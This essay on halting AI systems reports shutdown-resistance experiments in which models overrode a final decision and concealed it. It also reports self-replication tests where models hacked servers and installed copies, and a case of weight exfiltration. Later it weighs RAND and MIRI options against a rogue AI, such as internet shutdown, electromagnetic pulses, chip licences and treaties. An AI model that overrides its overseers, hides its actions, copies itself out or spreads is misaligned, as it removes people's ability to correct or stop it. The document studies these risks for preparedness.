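Lynch and colleagues looked for this problem in newer models, using more realistic simulations. In one, an AI laboratory planned a training run that its research agent had objected to, and the project leader told the agent that the decision was final. This simulation tests whether a model accepts correction rather than shutdown, but an agent that overrides a final decision about its project may also override an order to stop.

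The researchers ran the simulation 20 times on each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run without permission in 19 simulations and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did. Most models interfered openly at least once, including GPT-5.5 in seven simulations and Claude Opus 4.8 in five. Grok 4.3 did so in three, which shows that an earlier model's results on one test are a poor guide to how a later model will behave on a different one.

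Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote more often than any other model that it might be in a test, doing so in 12 of its 20 runs. It interfered covertly in seven of those 12 runs (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%). These rates are too close, and the runs too few, to show whether suspicion made any difference. A model may also suspect a test without writing so, and its written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision.

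Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs but give only a rough idea of how often. By the statistical method that Lynch and colleagues use, five cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate of 11% to 47%, and none in 20 with a rate of up to 16%. They also searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted the details to particular models, so a low rate may mean only that nobody found the situation in which that model fails.

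Records of real use avoid some of these problems. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a review by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. The review found 698 cases, or about 0.4%, in which a system acted against the user's intentions or behaved deceptively or covertly. These cases include far more than resistance to shutdown, so the rate for shutdown alone could be much lower. But users rarely need to stop a system in an emergency, so the transcripts contain little evidence about how systems would respond.

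None of these experiments reproduces an emergency in which a model is running a real service, several people are giving it orders and stopping it would do harm. They do show that changing a few words can take the same model from almost always resisting shutdown to almost never resisting it, so the resistance rate from any one test is a poor guide to a new situation. A company would learn more by stopping its own agent without warning on an ordinary working day, with clerks ready to take over and an order as brief as the one its finance director would send in a hurry.

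## Stopping an AI system that no single operator controls

A company can rehearse stopping its own agent because it controls the agent's credentials and the machines the agent runs on. Nobody has that kind of control over an open-weight model, since its developer can shut down its own copies but not those other people have downloaded. A developer would have the same problem with a system that had copied itself onto other people's computers.

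### Copies beyond the developer's reach

The British government's AI Security Institute tests leading models. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that developers cannot repair models whose weights have been published. Users can cheaply remove the refusals a model learned in training and switch off any monitoring software around it. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, the developer cannot patch copies it doesn't host.

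In 2025 the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. If the gap stays that small, withdrawing a closed model keeps a dangerous ability from the public for less than a year. The delay may still be worthwhile, because defenders can use those months to prepare.

The software around a model can also keep running after the model is shut off. Suppose the invented company has set up its payment agent to switch to a second model whenever the first doesn't respond, so that it can keep working during an outage. An attacker then rewrites the agent's instructions, and the first model's developer notices the false payments and cuts the company off. The agent's program, which still has the bank login, then sends the same instructions to the second model. A fallback like this makes a shutdown less disruptive, as when customers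 of Fable 5 could turn to Opus 4.8, but it can also keep a compromised agent running.

### Whether a model could spread by itself

A model replicates itself if it sets up a working copy on another computer. The AI Security Institute tests the separate skills this would take, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 such tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves and stay installed. The tests are simplified, and the institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

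Palisade Research has since tested the whole sequence by instructing models to break into a server, copy a model and its surrounding software onto it, and start the copy (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, each succeeded in 33%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time.

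The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. If Anthropic had then cut off Opus 4.6, the Qwen copy would have kept running. In another trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

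The targets were much easier to break into than real ones. Each had a single, simple weakness and no defences, and stored login details where an intruder could find them. The researchers also told the model where to find the target and supplied machines with suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle. Breaking in may be a smaller obstacle, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, two months later, though they were trying to do well on a test, not to spread.

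Whether a spreading system grows or dies out depends on how quickly people remove its copies. Suppose each copy attacks one server an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, the rate Palisade measured on the third machine in a chain. Each copy then makes a new one about every 17 hours, so the total shrinks only if people remove copies in less than 17 hours on average. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If removing a copy took that long, the total would grow unless fewer than one attack in 240 succeeded. Nobody knows the success rate against ordinary, defended servers. Growth would also slow as suitable machines ran out.

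A model also has to try to copy itself, and according to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. In one earlier experiment, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in at least 35% of trials, against a comparison rate of 0.5%, but only after researchers had trained it on documents implying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

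A self-spreading AI system seems more likely to start with someone releasing it deliberately than with a model escaping on its own. Criminals already release software that spreads by itself, and the smaller Qwen models run on hardware that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

Copies of open-weight models already run beyond their developers' control. A self-spreading system that runs on poorly protected servers is plausible, though nobody has shown one surviving outside a test. It would have no single off switch, but the owner of each machine it occupied could turn that machine off. Those machines would be hard to find, because large file transfers and heavy chip use are normal wherever people work with AI. A worldwide system that could overpower governments is far beyond anything these experiments demonstrate.

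### Shutting down the internet

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and officials expect it to cause an imminent catastrophe. He examines three responses that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might attempt alone at short notice. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, but expects them to be better whenever people know where the system is.

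Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the system to spread and for its copies to coordinate. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks that constantly exchange lists of the addresses each can reach. If the companies that run the largest backbone networks all withdrew their lists at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a full list of them. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might reverse it automatically.

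The United States has more influence over the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because other computers keep copies of the records. An AI could use the numbers directly and might not need the names, so a shutdown might hinder people more than the AI.

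Governments could also disconnect cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and he considers it physically impossible to do quickly enough to be useful.

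Payments, emergency services and the control systems of power plants and factories all depend on the internet to some extent, so shutting it down without preparation would do massive economic harm and could endanger lives. A shutdown would also leave existing copies of the AI system in place. People would then have to find and remove those copies around the world without using the internet. Facebook's engineers faced a similar problem on a smaller scale when they had to repair a network they could no longer use.

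### Destroying electronics

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The pulse's electric field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components connected to it.

The strongest effects cover a surprisingly small area. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than 75% of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

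15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

They would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown time to recover after each one.

Even then, the computers might survive. A building with metal walls and no windows cuts the pulse's field to a tenth, and large data centres may be well shielded. Long wires pick up far more energy than short ones, so the pulse could wreck the power grid and leave the AI's hardware intact. Losing the grid might still cut off the AI's electricity, but hospitals and water pumps would lose power too. Vermeer thinks the real effect probably can't be known without setting off a pulse.

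The pulse would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might strike back. Vermeer concludes that it may not be viable and would make sense only against a threat to the survival of the government or humanity.

Here the remedy could easily rival the harm. The earlier condition for a worthwhile stop, that the likely harm *p* × *H* exceeds the cost *C*, assumed that the stop would work. If it works only with probability *q*, the condition becomes

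*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose officials think a catastrophe is 50% likely and give the pulse a 10% chance of preventing it. Using the pulse would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than 20 times as bad as the pulse and any war that followed. This calculation is still too favorable to the pulse, because a failed attempt would leave people without the power and communications they needed to try anything else.

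### Releasing software against software

Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised program. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

Both would have to break into computers that the rogue AI already occupied, and adapt as it fought back. The vermin would ideally have an off switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. People could therefore end up with a second self-spreading system they could not stop.

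An AI built to hunt down a rogue AI would need enough independence to defeat a capable opponent and enough restraint to remain under human control, and Vermeer doubts that one system could have both. The hunter would have an important advantage in computing power, because it could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI would have to rely on machines it had broken into.

Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative. He does not estimate how many copies they could remove or how much damage they might do to ordinary computers. He suggests governments might use the programs first, then restrict the internet, and keep the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the programs need the network to reach their targets and would lose their own data centres in a pulse.

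### Switches that have to exist beforehand

Vermeer concludes that countries should plan together before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) similarly urges developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, has made the most detailed list of what governments would need. Its *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* grades how ready the technology for each measure was in 2025. "High" means that no technological obstacle remains, and "low" means that no working prototype exists.

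| Measure | What has to exist before a crisis | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip sales | Records of where past and new shipments went | High |
| Chips that report their location | Secure hardware inside the chips | Low |
| Registered data centres | AI chips gathered in a small number of declared sites | Medium |
| Inspection of data centres | Inspectors who can count the chips | High |
| Restrictions at the data centre | Equipment to disconnect chips or limit their use | High |
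| Controls built into chips | Secure chips, and proof that factories made them to specification | Low |

A measure can get a high grade even if governments lack the legal authority or staff to carry it out. The measures also depend on one another, since inspectors can only visit data centres they know about.

A register of large data centres would help most against a leading model that needs many chips. Officials would know whom to call, and staff at the site could cut the power. But a register would miss a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on a single rented chip in a small firm's server room. MIRI's researchers hope to exempt home computers from monitoring, but accept that they may not be able to if capable models have already spread. They say tracking down a rogue AI on many such machines could be "effectively impossible".

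Another proposal is to make it harder for such a system to acquire resources. Cloud companies, payment services and online job platforms could check that each customer is a real person. The AI Security Institute tests whether AI systems can pass identity checks, and its results give some reason for caution about this approach.

Controls built into chips could cover machines outside the register, but manufacturers have to add them before selling the chips. MIRI's researchers cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had a control and no old chips wore out, about 90% of the computing power would have one by the end. The other 10% would be the computing power that existed at the start, which was enough to run all the models of that time.

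A chip could also be designed to work only while it holds a current, digitally signed licence. A regulator could then stop the chip by not renewing the licence, without sending the chip any message. This would help if the network was down or the chip's owner refused to cooperate. OpenAI's Control Room uses a similar principle for research jobs, where each stored permission expires within 35 seconds.

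A chip licence would have to last long enough that a brief fault at the regulator did not shut down data centres. If 30-day licences came up for renewal on different days, chips would keep running for an average of 15 days after renewals stopped. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but a hospital using the chips would depend more heavily on the licensing service. The scheme would also need chips with clocks that owners could not turn back, a secure way to sign licences, and rules about who may withhold them. If governments shut down the internet to contain a rogue AI, they would need another way to deliver renewals to the chips they wanted to keep running.

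### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into its chips. In May 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill would require technology to detect when chips are illegally moved abroad, and would leave room for remote kill switches later. Chinese officials alleged that Nvidia's chips already had backdoors.

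Nvidia replied that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that hackers who gained control of a built-in switch could disable chips in medical scanners, air traffic radar and data centres. It cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the existence of government access made people trust it less. Nvidia accepts optional software that the owner controls, such as a tool for wiping a lost phone, but considers a permanent hardware switch a defect that the owner cannot remove.

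Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could turn off. But the security problem is real, because someone who stole the signing key for a worldwide switch could do more damage in an hour than most of the incidents the switch was meant to stop.

Advocates of hardware controls could answer that software controls may be easier to get round than other methods, as MIRI's researchers point out, and that an owner who wants to misuse a chip will not volunteer to install them. A control that the manufacturer documents and outside experts test also differs from the secret backdoor that Nvidia condemns, although it could still have flaws.

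The risk also depends heavily on the design. If a chip only reports its location, an attacker who broke that function could learn where the chip was or hide its movements, but could not use it to turn the chip off. With expiring licences, someone who stole the signing key could keep forbidden chips running, but would have to block renewals to stop legitimate ones. A remote command that disables chips immediately is the most dangerous design, and Nvidia's objection is strongest against it. For large, registered data centres, governments could avoid the problem by using on-site switches, which already have a high readiness grade.

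### An agreed halt

MIRI wants governments to use these measures to build a capacity to halt dangerous AI development everywhere by agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) set out a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that makes the treaty harder to verify or that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

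Countries that stayed out of a coalition might carry on. MIRI replies that a coalition could succeed without worldwide membership if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible for training the largest models, because only a few dozen factories make the most advanced chips. It is much less convincing for stopping copies of a small model that people can already run on a single chip.

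A halt to training would not stop a system that was already running. It would mainly help by keeping anyone from building a system as capable as the one Vermeer describes. If one already existed, governments would have to restrict inference too, which means monitoring far more machines and interrupting services that people use. MIRI's researchers expect that leaders may act only after a serious emergency. By then, governments would have to start tracking chips that had been changing hands for years.

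Governments would also need to agree on how to end a halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it still unclear which conditions should determine when to relax the limits. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty in June, but it could negotiate with a single government. Under a treaty, each country might suspect the others of setting impossible conditions to protect their own positions, which would give it a reason to leave early or never join.
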